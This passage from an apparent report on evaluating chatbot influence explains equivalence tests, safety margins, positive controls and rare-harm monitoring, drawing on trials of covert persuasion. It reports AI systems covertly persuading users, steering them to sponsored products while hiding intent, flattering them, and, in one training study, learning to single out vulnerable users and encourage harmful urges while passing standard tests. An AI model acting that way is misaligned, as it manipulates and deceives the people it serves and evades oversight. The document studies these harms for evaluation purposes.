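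These shares rise near elections. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of American conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, around ten times the September share. Velez and colleagues ended the covert persuasion on 28 September, so their trial missed that peak. Trial results should therefore state when the trial ran as well as how long it lasted, at least for political subjects.

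Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be politically engaged and hard to persuade. This may be true of a presidential race. But Anthropic found that users asked Claude for help with comparing the options or making a choice far more often when the subject was a ballot measure or the election of a judge. Voters usually know little about such contests, so advice could have more influence there.

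Shopping shows what can happen when the user asks for a recommendation. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. They chose a sponsored book at these rates:

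| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% |

The chatbot sold sponsored books about 20 percentage points less often when its intent was hidden, but still 14 points more often than the neutral chatbot did. Few participants noticed the bias. The researchers scored how accurately each person could name the promoted books, counting anyone who saw no bias as zero, and participants who used the chatbot with hidden intent averaged 9.5%.

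This was also an assigned task, and the participants had little at stake, since about two-thirds of them preferred a one-dollar bonus to the book they had chosen. But the task resembles real shopping in that anyone who asks a chatbot which book to buy gives it a chance to influence the choice, so the share of people reached is close to 100%. The small covert effect on views about basic income therefore gives no assurance that a shopping assistant's effect would also be small.

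### What a less discreet chatbot could do

The field experiment supports the narrow claim that a chatbot that mentions one policy in a sentence or two, when the chance arises, moves its users' views on that policy very little. The size of the effect depends on how many people the remarks reach. If they had reached everyone, the best estimate would be 0.068 SD instead of 0.034, and the interval would extend to 0.136.

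A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise its subject more often or argue more forcefully. Velez and colleagues argue that this would risk discovery, because their participants noticed even the restrained version. Compared with the control group, people in the covert arm agreed more that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (0.12 SD), and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). The overt conversation raised the "trying to persuade" rating by 1.55 SD compared with the chat about autumn.

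It is unclear how much this would deter a company. Participants in the covert arm said they were less inclined to continue, but during the eight weeks they sent about as many messages as other participants and trusted the platform about as much. They also knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive content, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users. Outside audits could be a stronger deterrent. A hidden instruction has to show up in the chatbot's replies, so auditors could send the same questions repeatedly and watch for a change.

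A company could also increase its influence without making any single reply more suspicious. It could change its home page, which is how Velez and colleagues raised exposure from a third to 60% in three weeks. It could choose biased sources for the chatbot's web searches. It could also train the model to persuade, whereas Velez and colleagues changed only the model's instructions. Simon describes a British experiment with more than 42,000 people and 19 models in which training for persuasion increased a model's effect more than greater model size did.

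The assistant in the field experiment also did not use most of its openings to argue its side. If it had done so in all 18 conversations with an opening, and each had added 0.03 SD, the total would have been about 0.5 SD, more than the overt conversation achieved. That extrapolation goes far beyond the data, since repeated arguments may become less persuasive and users might leave. The effect may also be smaller because Velez and colleagues would expect less movement on a polarized issue, and they had paid people to keep talking to the chatbot.

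In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the public noticed quickly. Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot that raised its subject in about one conversation in thirty. They did not test anything between that and Grok's behaviour, so a regulator cannot learn from their trial how much influence a company could gain before its users noticed.

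## How to show that an effect is small enough

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views on basic income by an estimated 0.034 standard deviations. To call that small enough, a developer needs a limit to compare it with and evidence that the true effect is not much larger than the estimate. An ordinary significance test provides neither, because researchers use it to show that an effect exists.

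### Why "no significant effect" is weak evidence

In a significance test, researchers assume that the effect is zero and reject that assumption only if it would make their data very surprising. If the data are unsurprising, the effect may be zero, or the trial may have been too small to detect an effect that exists.

Suppose a developer gives a chatbot to 20 people and compares them with 20 others. The chatbot's true effect is 0.36 SD, the same as that of the overt conversation about basic income. The standard error is √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.316 SD, so the result will be significant only if the estimate exceeds 1.96 × 0.316 ≈ 0.62 SD. That happens in about one trial in five, and in the other four the developer can truthfully report that the trial found no significant effect. Fewer participants would make this report more likely, so the developer has an incentive to recruit as few people as possible.

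Researchers often mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect. In *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal. In almost all of them, the conclusion was based on a nonsignificant result.

"No significant effect" can also describe a strong result. Velez and colleagues asked a question about basic income in seven weekly surveys during the covert persuasion and found no significant effect in any of them. At least 2,328 people answered each time, the largest weekly estimate was 0.023 SD, and the largest standard error was 0.020, so the upper confidence bound was never above 0.056 SD. In the trial with 40 people, the upper bound would be 0.52 SD even if the estimate were exactly zero.

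### The equivalence test

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Let τ be the true average effect and δ the safety margin. Researchers presume that τ ≥ δ, which means that the system is unacceptable, and give up this presumption only if

τ̂ + 1.645 × SE < δ,

where τ̂ is the estimate and SE its standard error. In other words, the upper confidence bound has to lie below the margin. A system whose effect is exactly δ passes 5% of the time, and a worse system passes less often. A small trial has a large standard error and will usually fail, which gives the developer a reason to recruit more people.

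This one-sided form, which drug researchers call a non-inferiority test, suits outcomes with a known bad direction, such as movement towards the side a chatbot argues for. If a shift in either direction would be a problem, researchers also have to show that the effect is above −δ. They run two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, and the system must pass both. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval, τ̂ ± 1.645 × SE, to lie entirely between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% because it leaves out 5% on each side. The chance of wrongly passing a system is still at most 5%, because the true effect cannot be both too high and too low.

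The procedure comes from research on generic drugs, whose makers have to show that a copy delivers about as much of the drug into the blood as the original. In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, Schuirmann (1987), a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), compared the procedure with the method companies used at the time. They declared two drugs equivalent if the difference between them was not significant and the study had an estimated power of at least 80%. Power is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size, here a difference right at the limit.

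Schuirmann showed that this condition produces absurd verdicts, although it looks like a remedy for small trials. Suppose a study of 12 people has a limit of 20 units and finds a difference of 10. If the standard error is 6, the difference is not significant, the estimated power is sufficient, and the drug passes. If the standard error is 2, the study is three times as precise, but the difference is now significant and the drug fails. The two one-sided tests give the opposite verdicts. They multiply the standard error by 1.81 instead of 1.645 because the study is so small, which gives upper bounds of 20.9 and 13.6 units, so only the more precise study passes. A chatbot developer who reports "no significant effect in a well-powered trial" is still using the older rule.

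### Four verdicts from one trial

The covert-persuasion estimate has a standard error of 0.018 SD, so its upper bound is

0.034 + 1.645 × 0.018 ≈ 0.064 SD.

The result would pass with a margin of 0.10 SD and fail with a margin of 0.05 SD. Velez and colleagues recoded the question about $1,500 a month as a yes/no vote. The estimate for that question is 1 percentage point with a standard error of 1.36, so the upper bound is 1 + 1.645 × 1.36 ≈ 3.2 points.

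Lakens points out that a significance test and an equivalence test can combine in four ways. With margins invented for illustration, this one trial produces all four:

| Outcome | Margin | Upper bound | Detectably above zero? | Shown to be below the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-question index | 0.10 SD | 0.064 SD | Yes | Yes |
| Three-question index | 0.05 SD | 0.064 SD | Yes | No |
| Yes/no vote | 4 points | 3.2 points | No | Yes |
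| Yes/no vote | 1 point | 3.2 points | No | No |

For a safety claim, the first row is a better result than the last, even though a newspaper could report the first as "AI shifts voters' views" and the last as "AI has no effect on votes". The last result doesn't rule out that the hidden instruction changed the votes of three people in a hundred.

The failure in the second row has little to do with the size of the trial. If the hidden instruction had done nothing, a trial this precise would have passed the test at the 0.05 margin about 87% of the time. But failing the test does not prove that the effect is above the margin, and as Schuirmann notes, a further study could still show that it is below.

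Drug regulators often use a stricter error rate. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) normally bases the limit on a two-sided 95% interval, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and halves the rate of wrongly passed treatments to 2.5%. The upper bounds on the covert effect would then be 0.069 SD and 3.7 points. With a margin of 0.065 SD, the result would pass at the 5% error rate but fail at 2.5%, so researchers have to set both the margin and the error rate in advance.

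### How many people it takes

Suppose a regulator set the margin for the yes/no vote at 1 point, and that the hidden instruction in fact had no effect. The sample needed for an 80% chance of passing follows from the standard error. When the true effect is zero, 80% of estimates fall below 0.842 standard errors. For all of those to pass, the trial needs

0.842 × SE + 1.645 × SE ≤ 1 point, so SE ≤ 0.402 points.

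The actual standard error was 1.36. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the sample would have to be (1.36/0.402)² ≈ 11.4 times as large, or about 29,000 respondents instead of 2,566. With 2,566, a harmless instruction would have had an 18% chance of passing, and only if the estimate had been below −1.2 points, as though the persuasion had backfired.

The required sample depends on the distance between the margin and the true effect. The same calculation for other cases gives:

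| Margin | Respondents needed if the true effect is zero | Respondents needed if the true effect is half a point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| 3 points | 3,300 | 4,700 |
| 2 points | 7,300 | 13,000 |
| 1 point | 29,000 | 117,000 |

If the true effect equals the margin, a larger sample does not help, because the system passes 5% of the time at any size.

Velez and colleagues e-mailed 4.97 million registered voters to get 2,566 respondents. At that rate, 29,000 respondents would take about 57 million invitations, but the voter files of the three states contained only 12.1 million usable addresses. A company with a popular chatbot could avoid this shortage by recruiting among its own users. Money is less of an obstacle, since paying 29,000 people $4 a week for eight weeks and $10 for the final survey would cost about $1.2 million.

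Better measurement can reduce the number of participants needed. The final survey had 1,154 people in the covert arm and 1,412 across the two comparison arms, which would ordinarily give a standard error of nearly 0.04 SD on the index. Velez and colleagues cut it to 0.018, mainly by adjusting for each person's six earlier answers about basic income. Recruiting nearly five times as many people would have improved precision by about as much. The adjustment helped less with the yes/no vote, which also doesn't distinguish strong support from mild support.

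Showing that an effect falls within a small margin requires many participants if the analysis can't adjust for their earlier answers. Lakens calculates that a two-sided test with a margin of 0.1 SD needs 1,713 people per group for 80% power. He adds that usually only a pooled analysis of several trials will be large enough for margins this narrow. Pooling is harder for chatbots than for drugs because the developer may have replaced the model by the time of the next trial.

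### Who sets the margin

Researchers can use statistical theory to test whether an effect falls within a margin, but not to choose the margin. Schuirmann says it should be chosen by experts in drugs and medicine, "not by the statistician!" Those experts can draw on decades of experience with blood levels and symptoms, but researchers have far less to draw on when choosing a margin for a chatbot's influence on opinion.

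Lakens suggests that psychologists who have no better grounds for choosing a margin could use the smallest effect that their sample gives them enough power to test, which is 0.41 SD with 100 people per group. This may be reasonable in basic research, but it would be a poor rule for safety because the margin would depend on the developer's budget. The overt conversation moved people by 0.36 SD, so a developer with a small budget could count open, sustained persuasion as an acceptable effect. The European Medicines Agency rejects "an arbitrary achievable margin" when researchers use one to show that a drug works, and tells them to admit that a trial of feasible size cannot answer the question. For safety, it says the margin should be based on an acceptable increase in risk.

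A margin stated in standard deviations (SD) can also look stricter than it is. The overt conversation moved the index by 0.36 SD and the yes/no vote by 21 percentage points, or about 58 points per SD. If smaller effects follow the same ratio, a margin of 0.10 SD would allow nearly six voters in a hundred to change sides. Anyone setting a margin should therefore first translate it into votes, money or whatever else is at stake.

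For political influence, the margin could be based on the size of election victories. Each voter who switches sides changes the gap between the sides by two votes. If a share u of voters uses the chatbot, and it switches x percent of them in the same direction, the gap moves by 2ux points. Suppose 30% of voters use it and a regulator wants to protect every contest decided by more than 1 point. The margin is then 1/(2 × 0.3) ≈ 1.7 points, and a trial as precise as the one by Velez and colleagues would need about 10,600 respondents.

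No margin that an experiment could practically test is small enough to protect the closest elections. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. Gore would have won if 269 Bush voters, or 0.0045% of all voters, had switched to him. If every voter used the chatbot, an experiment would need more than a billion respondents to rule out an effect that small. A regulator has to accept some risk in very close races or find another way to protect them.

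A company could also use existing advertising as the standard, arguing that society already tolerates that much influence. Velez and colleagues describe their covert effect as comparable to that of campaign advertisements on how favourably people see a candidate. But viewers know when they are seeing an advertisement, and the opposing side can answer it in public. People have neither protection against a hidden instruction. The trial would also fail this standard, because the margin would be about the size of the estimate and the upper bound would exceed it.

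### How the FDA set margins for diabetes drugs

Drug regulators have had to choose a margin for harm before. Companies win approval for diabetes drugs by showing that they lower blood sugar, but people with diabetes are also at high risk of heart disease, and a drug could make that risk worse. In the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance for drug companies, the agency based its rules on the risk ratio, which is the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events with the drug divided by the rate without it:

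| Upper limit of the 95% interval for the risk ratio | What the company had to do |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or above | Collect more safety data, if necessary in a large new trial, before applying for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Usually run a further trial after approval to bring the limit below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Usually nothing more |

The FDA did not explain in the guidance why it chose 1.8 and 1.3, but the first margin takes far fewer events to meet. With groups of equal size and rare events, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is about 2/√(number of events). If a drug has no effect on the heart, a trial needs about 90 events to have an 80% chance of ruling out a risk ratio of 1.8, and about 460 to have the same chance of ruling out 1.3. Having two margins therefore let a company start selling a drug after a moderate amount of testing and finish the testing while the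 drug was on sale.

The FDA also warned that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper limit stayed below 1.8. In a very large trial, the upper limit can fall below a generous margin even when the effect is plainly harmful, so a regulator should look at the estimate as well as the upper limit.

The FDA has since dropped these margins. It withdrew the 2008 guidance in *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) because none of the completed heart trials had found a higher risk of events caused by blocked blood vessels, and some had found a lower one. The replacement, which the FDA still lists as a draft, instead recommends a minimum amount of patient experience with each drug, including 1,500 patients who have taken it for at least a year and 600 with established heart disease.

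A regulator could use the same two stages for chatbots, with a loose margin before release and a strict one afterwards. This would work better for harms that a company can stop by withdrawing the system than for harm to an election, which cannot be rerun. The drug margins were dropped because a series of trials found no harm. That reason does not apply to chatbots, because many trials have found that they can change people's minds.

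### Showing that the trial could have found an effect

A system can also pass because of a flaw in the trial, such as participants not using it. Suppose a chatbot moves its users by 0.12 SD, above the margin of 0.10 SD. If half the people assigned to it never open it, the average effect in that arm falls to 0.06 SD. With a standard error of 0.018 SD, the upper confidence bound would be about 0.09 SD, and the system would pass.

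Drug researchers call a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one its "assay sensitivity". ICH E10, an international guideline on control groups that the FDA publishes, explains why this matters more when the aim is to show that a difference is small. Researchers who want to find an effect work hard to avoid mistakes that would hide it, but the same mistakes help researchers who hope for a small difference. These researchers still have a strong reason to prevent errors that only add noise, because noise widens the interval and makes the test harder to pass.

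The remedy is a positive control, an arm that receives something known to cause the effect. According to the FDA, a study meant to show that a drug does not have a particular side effect should ordinarily include a second drug known to cause it. If the trial fails to detect the side effect of the second drug, it cannot show that the new drug is free of it.

The overt conversation served this purpose in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. Its large effect shows that these participants could change their minds about basic income and that the three questions could detect the change. A developer who wants to claim that a chatbot has little influence could add a similar arm without recruiting many more people, since the overt arm contained only a fifth of the participants.

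Google DeepMind's health experiments had no such arm. Neither kind of steering detectably changed behaviour in them, but that may be because the steering was weak or because hardly anything affects the measure they used.

The overt conversation took place inside the survey, immediately before the questions, so it could not show whether the platform had failed to deliver its remarks in the covert trial. The earlier test with social media partly fills this gap, because it ran on the platform itself and moved attitudes by 0.168 SD. However, Velez and colleagues had not preregistered that test and had directed participants to the subject. The conversation logs also show how many remarks reached people.

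Both effects are well above any margin a regulator is likely to choose. A trial that detects a shift of 0.36 SD could still miss one of 0.05 SD, for instance if its questions had too few answer options to record a slight change of mind. A better positive control would have an effect close to the margin. Researchers could create one by shortening the overt conversation until it moved people by about δ in a preliminary trial. The FDA's guideline likewise suggests testing several doses of a drug in the same trial.

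### Several outcomes at once

"Does not manipulate" covers many outcomes, such as beliefs, votes, purchases and trust, each on many topics. To be certified for all of them, a system has to pass a separate test for each. Every test can stay at the 5% level, because if any effect is at or above its margin, the system can be certified only by passing a test it should fail, which happens at most 5% of the time.

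Requiring a system to pass every test reduces statistical power. If a harmless system has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has a 33% chance of passing all of them when there are five and an 11% chance when there are ten. To restore an 80% chance of passing all ten, the developer needs about 2.2 times as many participants, which for yes/no questions with a margin of 1 point means about 63,000 instead of 29,000. The increase is smaller when the outcomes are related, because a sample that happens to look good on one will tend to look good on the others.

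A developer might test ten outcomes and publish only the ones that passed. If all ten true effects were exactly at the margin, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. In the conspiracy experiment where belief rose but posting did not detectably change, a company could have misled readers by publishing the result on posts and leaving out the one on beliefs.

Developers can certify outcomes one by one if they make each test stricter. Dividing the 5% error rate among ten outcomes raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.58 and the upper bound on the covert effect from 0.064 to 0.080 SD, which would still be below a margin of 0.10 SD.

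In a significance test, correcting for the number of questions makes it harder to report a harm. Velez and colleagues asked participants nine questions about how they rated the platform, and four of the ratings were significantly worse under covert persuasion. Asking nine questions raises the probability that at least one result will look significant by chance, so they applied Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) by the number of questions. This raised the smallest p-value from about 0.005 to 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If they had asked a tenth question and found no effect on it, the figure would have been 0.054, and none of the four changes would have counted as significant. A company could therefore make signs of harm statistically insignificant by adding irrelevant questions.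 In an equivalence test that requires every outcome to pass, extra questions can only make it harder for the company to pass.

Preregistration, or publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results, prevents some of this selection. Velez and colleagues registered their plan two days after assigning people to groups but before collecting any outcomes, and they list six departures from it. Some of these departures made a small effect less likely, such as changes to the home page that brought up economic subjects more often.

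Two other decisions by the researchers would matter in a safety case. The plan did not specify how to turn the answers into a yes/no vote. The researchers later decided to count neutral answers as votes against, and the bound of 3.2 points depends on that decision. They also cancelled a second final survey, due four weeks after the first, because the first had shown such a small effect. That was a sensible way for researchers to save money, but a developer who did the same would be ending the search for harm as soon as the results looked good.

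A developer can also preregister a margin that is far too generous, or an outcome that rarely changes, so someone independent has to judge the plan before the trial starts. Registering one trial also doesn't stop a company from running five and publishing only one that passed. A system exactly at the margin would pass at least one of five trials 23% of the time. A regulator could prevent this by accepting only trials from a public registry and asking for the results of every trial the company registered there.

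## What an average hides: individual and rare harms

A safety margin for an average effect does not limit how many people a system harms. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, and a drastic change in a few people barely moves the average. Recruiting more participants does not reveal the shifts that cancel out, and detecting a very rare harm takes far more participants than most trials recruit.

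### How many people changed their minds

Suppose 50% of people would support a policy without a chatbot and 51% would support it after using one. Both of the following groups of 100 people fit these figures:

| Reaction to the chatbot | Almost nobody moves | Almost everybody moves |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the policy either way | 50 | 1 |
| Opposes it either way | 49 | 0 |
| Moves from opposition to support | 1 | 50 |
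| Moves from support to opposition | 0 | 49 |

Let p₀ be the share who support the policy without the chatbot and p₁ the share who support it with the chatbot. Anyone the chatbot wins over is a supporter with it and an opponent without it, so their share cannot exceed p₁ or 1 − p₀. It also has to be at least as large as the net gain. Therefore

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share won over ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀),

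which is anywhere from 1% to 50% in the example. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits bounds of this kind to a 2004 paper by Gadbury and colleagues.

The bounds can be wide even when a system passes an equivalence test. In Google DeepMind's health experiments, 40.7% of people changed sides after talking to the chatbot under non-explicit steering, a smaller share than among those who read the cards. Yet everyone in that 40.7% might have kept their original position if they had read the cards instead.

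A larger trial would measure p₀ and p₁ more precisely, but it would not narrow these bounds, because both columns of the table produce the same p₀ and p₁. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that even unlimited data cannot identify the share of people harmed, except in special cases. One such case is a policy that nobody would support without the chatbot, since the chatbot must then have won over every supporter. Kallus concludes that a change with no average effect cannot seriously be called harmless.

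Comparing the spread of opinion between arms does not help here either, because the spread of yes/no answers depends only on the share of people who say yes, which the average already gives.

### What earlier answers and assumptions add

Researchers can narrow the bounds by assuming that people's views are fairly stable. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) does this with an assumption about the correlation between a person's two potential outcomes. If the correlation in the example is not negative, people who would support the policy without the chatbot are at least as likely as others to support it with the chatbot, and the upper limit falls from 50% to 25.5%. If the correlation is at least 0.8, the limit falls to 5.5%. A high correlation is plausible for most political views, but researchers cannot confirm it from the trial.

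Subgroups can narrow the bounds without that assumption. Kallus computes them within each group and then averages the results. Suppose researchers had asked participants about the policy before the trial, and half had supported it:

| Answer before the trial | Support without the chatbot | Support with the chatbot | Share won over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 95% | 90% | 0% to 5% |
| Oppose | 5% | 12% | 7% to 12% |
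| Everyone | 50% | 51% | 3.5% to 8.5% |

The chatbot must have won over at least 3.5% of people, although average support for the policy rose by only 1 point. By the same calculation, it turned between 2.5% and 7.5% of people against the policy. A developer who reported only the average would miss both changes. But splitting participants into many small groups makes chance differences between the arms look like real effects in opposite directions.

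Repeated measurements can reveal more about individuals if researchers also vary the treatment. In a crossover trial, each person receives the treatment in some periods and not in others, in random order. This works for a drug that wears off, but someone a chatbot convinced in March may still be convinced in April. Researchers could instead have the chatbot argue about, say, ten of twenty topics, chosen at random for each person, and estimate how much its arguments tend to shift that person's views. They would have to assume that arguments about one topic do not affect views on the others.

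### Harms too rare for a trial

Suppose a chatbot convinces one user in 10,000 of a dangerous delusion, moving that person's belief from 0 to 100 on a 100-point scale. This raises the average by 0.01 points, or 0.0004 SD if the standard deviation is 25 points. No realistic trial could detect an average effect that small, so researchers have to count severe cases directly.

If each person has a probability p of suffering the harm, the chance of no cases in a trial of n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a trial with no cases gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications.

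The covert arm of the basic-income experiment had 1,422 people. The table shows what a trial of that size, and two larger ones, could establish if no participant suffered the harm:

| People using the chatbot | Upper bound on the harm rate | The same rate among a billion users | Chance of seeing no case if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,422 | 1 in 474 | 2.1 million people | 87% |
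| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 people | 5% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 people | Almost zero |

The figure of 2.1 million victims is an upper bound derived from a trial of 1,422 people that found none, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends combining the data with existing knowledge of the risk.

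The rule also assumes that every case counts against the chatbot. Psychosis and suicide happen without chatbots too, so there might well be some cases in both arms of a 30,000-person trial. Researchers would then have to show that the chatbot had not raised the rate, which takes many more participants.

### What rates from real conversations mean

Companies have far more data from ordinary use than from trials. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many of its users show signs of a crisis in a given week. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental-health patients at an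 American medical centre and found 28 whose chatbot use had worsened a psychosis, according to their notes.

| Source | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
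| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs that a distorted view had taken hold | 0.048% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose chatbot use worsened a psychosis | 0.013% |

In a service with a billion weekly users, 0.07% is 700,000 people a week. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of a crisis, whatever the cause, and some will have turned to ChatGPT because they were already ill. The figure is therefore not comparable to the 100,000 people who would be harmed if the service harmed one user in 10,000.

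Bergson and colleagues write that their figure, 0.013% of hospital patients over more than three years, "converges with" OpenAI's figures, which include an estimate that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. This agreement means little because a share of patients is not comparable to a share of messages. The hospital figure also depends on whether clinicians asked about chatbots and recorded the answer.

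Rare events are also hard to count. Suppose one user in 10,000 is in a psychotic crisis, and a detector finds every such user but also wrongly flags six others in 10,000. The measured rate would be 0.07%, and six out of seven cases would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. Counts can also be too low. Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for distortions that took hold a likely lower bound, because people who later regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

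Logs are better evidence about the chatbot's own behaviour. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in these sensitive areas. Because that estimate is about what the model wrote, reviewers can check it by reading the responses. Reviewers cannot tell from the logs how many crises the update prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same people with the older version. Total harm can also rise while the rate falls, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes. Nearly tripling the number of such conversations would cancel out a 65% reduction.

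Individual cases do not establish what caused the harm either. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts from users, relatives and others. These help describe the harm but not estimate how common it is, because nobody knows how many users the accounts represent. Bergson and colleagues judged that a chatbot had triggered new symptoms in previously healthy people in 3 of their 28 cases and amplified existing symptoms in 18, but they say their design cannot establish causation. According to the review *Characterizing the spiral*, no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

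### When training singles out a few users

Severe harm may be rare because few people are vulnerable, or because a model has learned to treat those people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this behaviour in a simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to earn a thumbs-up from users played by another language model. In one setting, the users told a chatbot therapist about urges, such as the urge to take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to act on them.

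Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful urges, it learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions. It encouraged their urges and behaved appropriately with everyone else. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored about the same as before the training.

An average effect would also hide a large effect on a few users. If a chatbot moved 2% of its users by a full standard deviation and left the others alone, the average effect would be 0.02 SD. In an experiment as precise as the basic-income one, the upper bound would be about 0.05 SD, and the system would easily pass with a margin of 0.10 SD. The covert arm would have included only about 28 users from the vulnerable 2%.

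Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, which worked only partly. They mixed safety examples into the training, which improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In one setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed ticket bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking.

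These findings come from simulated users and models that are now old. The researchers also described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent, although they report that the result held without such hints.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related problem that later arose with real users. After an April 2025 update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, among other changes, GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the ratings probably contributed. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Both findings support the idea that training on approval can reward harmful replies, but neither shows a model learning to single out vulnerable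 people.

### Monitoring after release

A developer could reply that trials do not need to find rare harms because monitoring will find them after release. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 1,422 people, but it would affect about 1,000 of the first 10 million users. Monitoring can also find problems that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI models to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse and then judge whether ChatGPT was at fault. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its behaviour in these conversations as in others.

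With the GPT-4o update, monitoring caught a problem that a trial had missed. OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who liked it, and released it although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

But monitoring finds only the problems a company looks for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first searched conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not psychological distress, so the company did not see how many disturbing conversations there were. Sheahan's method would also miss some of these conversations, because a user whose delusion the chatbot confirms may be delighted. The findings on thumbs-up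 ratings suggest that this is common. The method also covers only users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data.

A company may also find a harmful conversation too late to help the person in it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. A company can limit the damage by releasing a system to a small share of users first, but only if the harm appears quickly.

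Developers can also test a model on the rare conversations instead of waiting for them to occur. *DelusionEval* (2026) did this with long conversations from real users and found that current chatbots still behave in ways typical of delusional spirals, in which a chatbot and a user reinforce a false belief. Such a test measures the chatbot's replies, not their effect on people. It could also miss a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained if the test conversations lacked the cues that model had learned to respond to.

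A company could measure a new version's effect on people by assigning it at random and monitoring users. OpenAI already compares versions this way, but before the GPT-4o update it looked at ratings and usage. It could count signs of a crisis instead. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania each week with either version, the company would need about 865,000 people on each to have an 80% chance of showing that the new version adds less than one case per 10,000 users. A company with a billion users could do this with less than 0.1% of them on each version.

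False alarms would mostly cancel out in this comparison if the detector made them equally often with both versions, but so would any harm that both versions cause. The margin is also looser than it sounds, since one extra case per 10,000 users would mean 100,000 extra cases in a service with a billion users.

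## What informed consent does to a test of covert influence

A company can randomly assign its users different versions of a chatbot without telling them. Academic researchers usually have to explain an experiment to people and get their permission first, a step known as informed consent. This complicates a test of covert influence, because once people are told that a chatbot will try to turn them against basic income, the influence is no longer covert. But if the researchers leave this out, people agree to take part without knowing that the chatbot will try to change their views.

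Most trials tell participants only part of the truth. The results apply to ordinary users only if people who know they are in a study react like people who don't.

### What the rules allow

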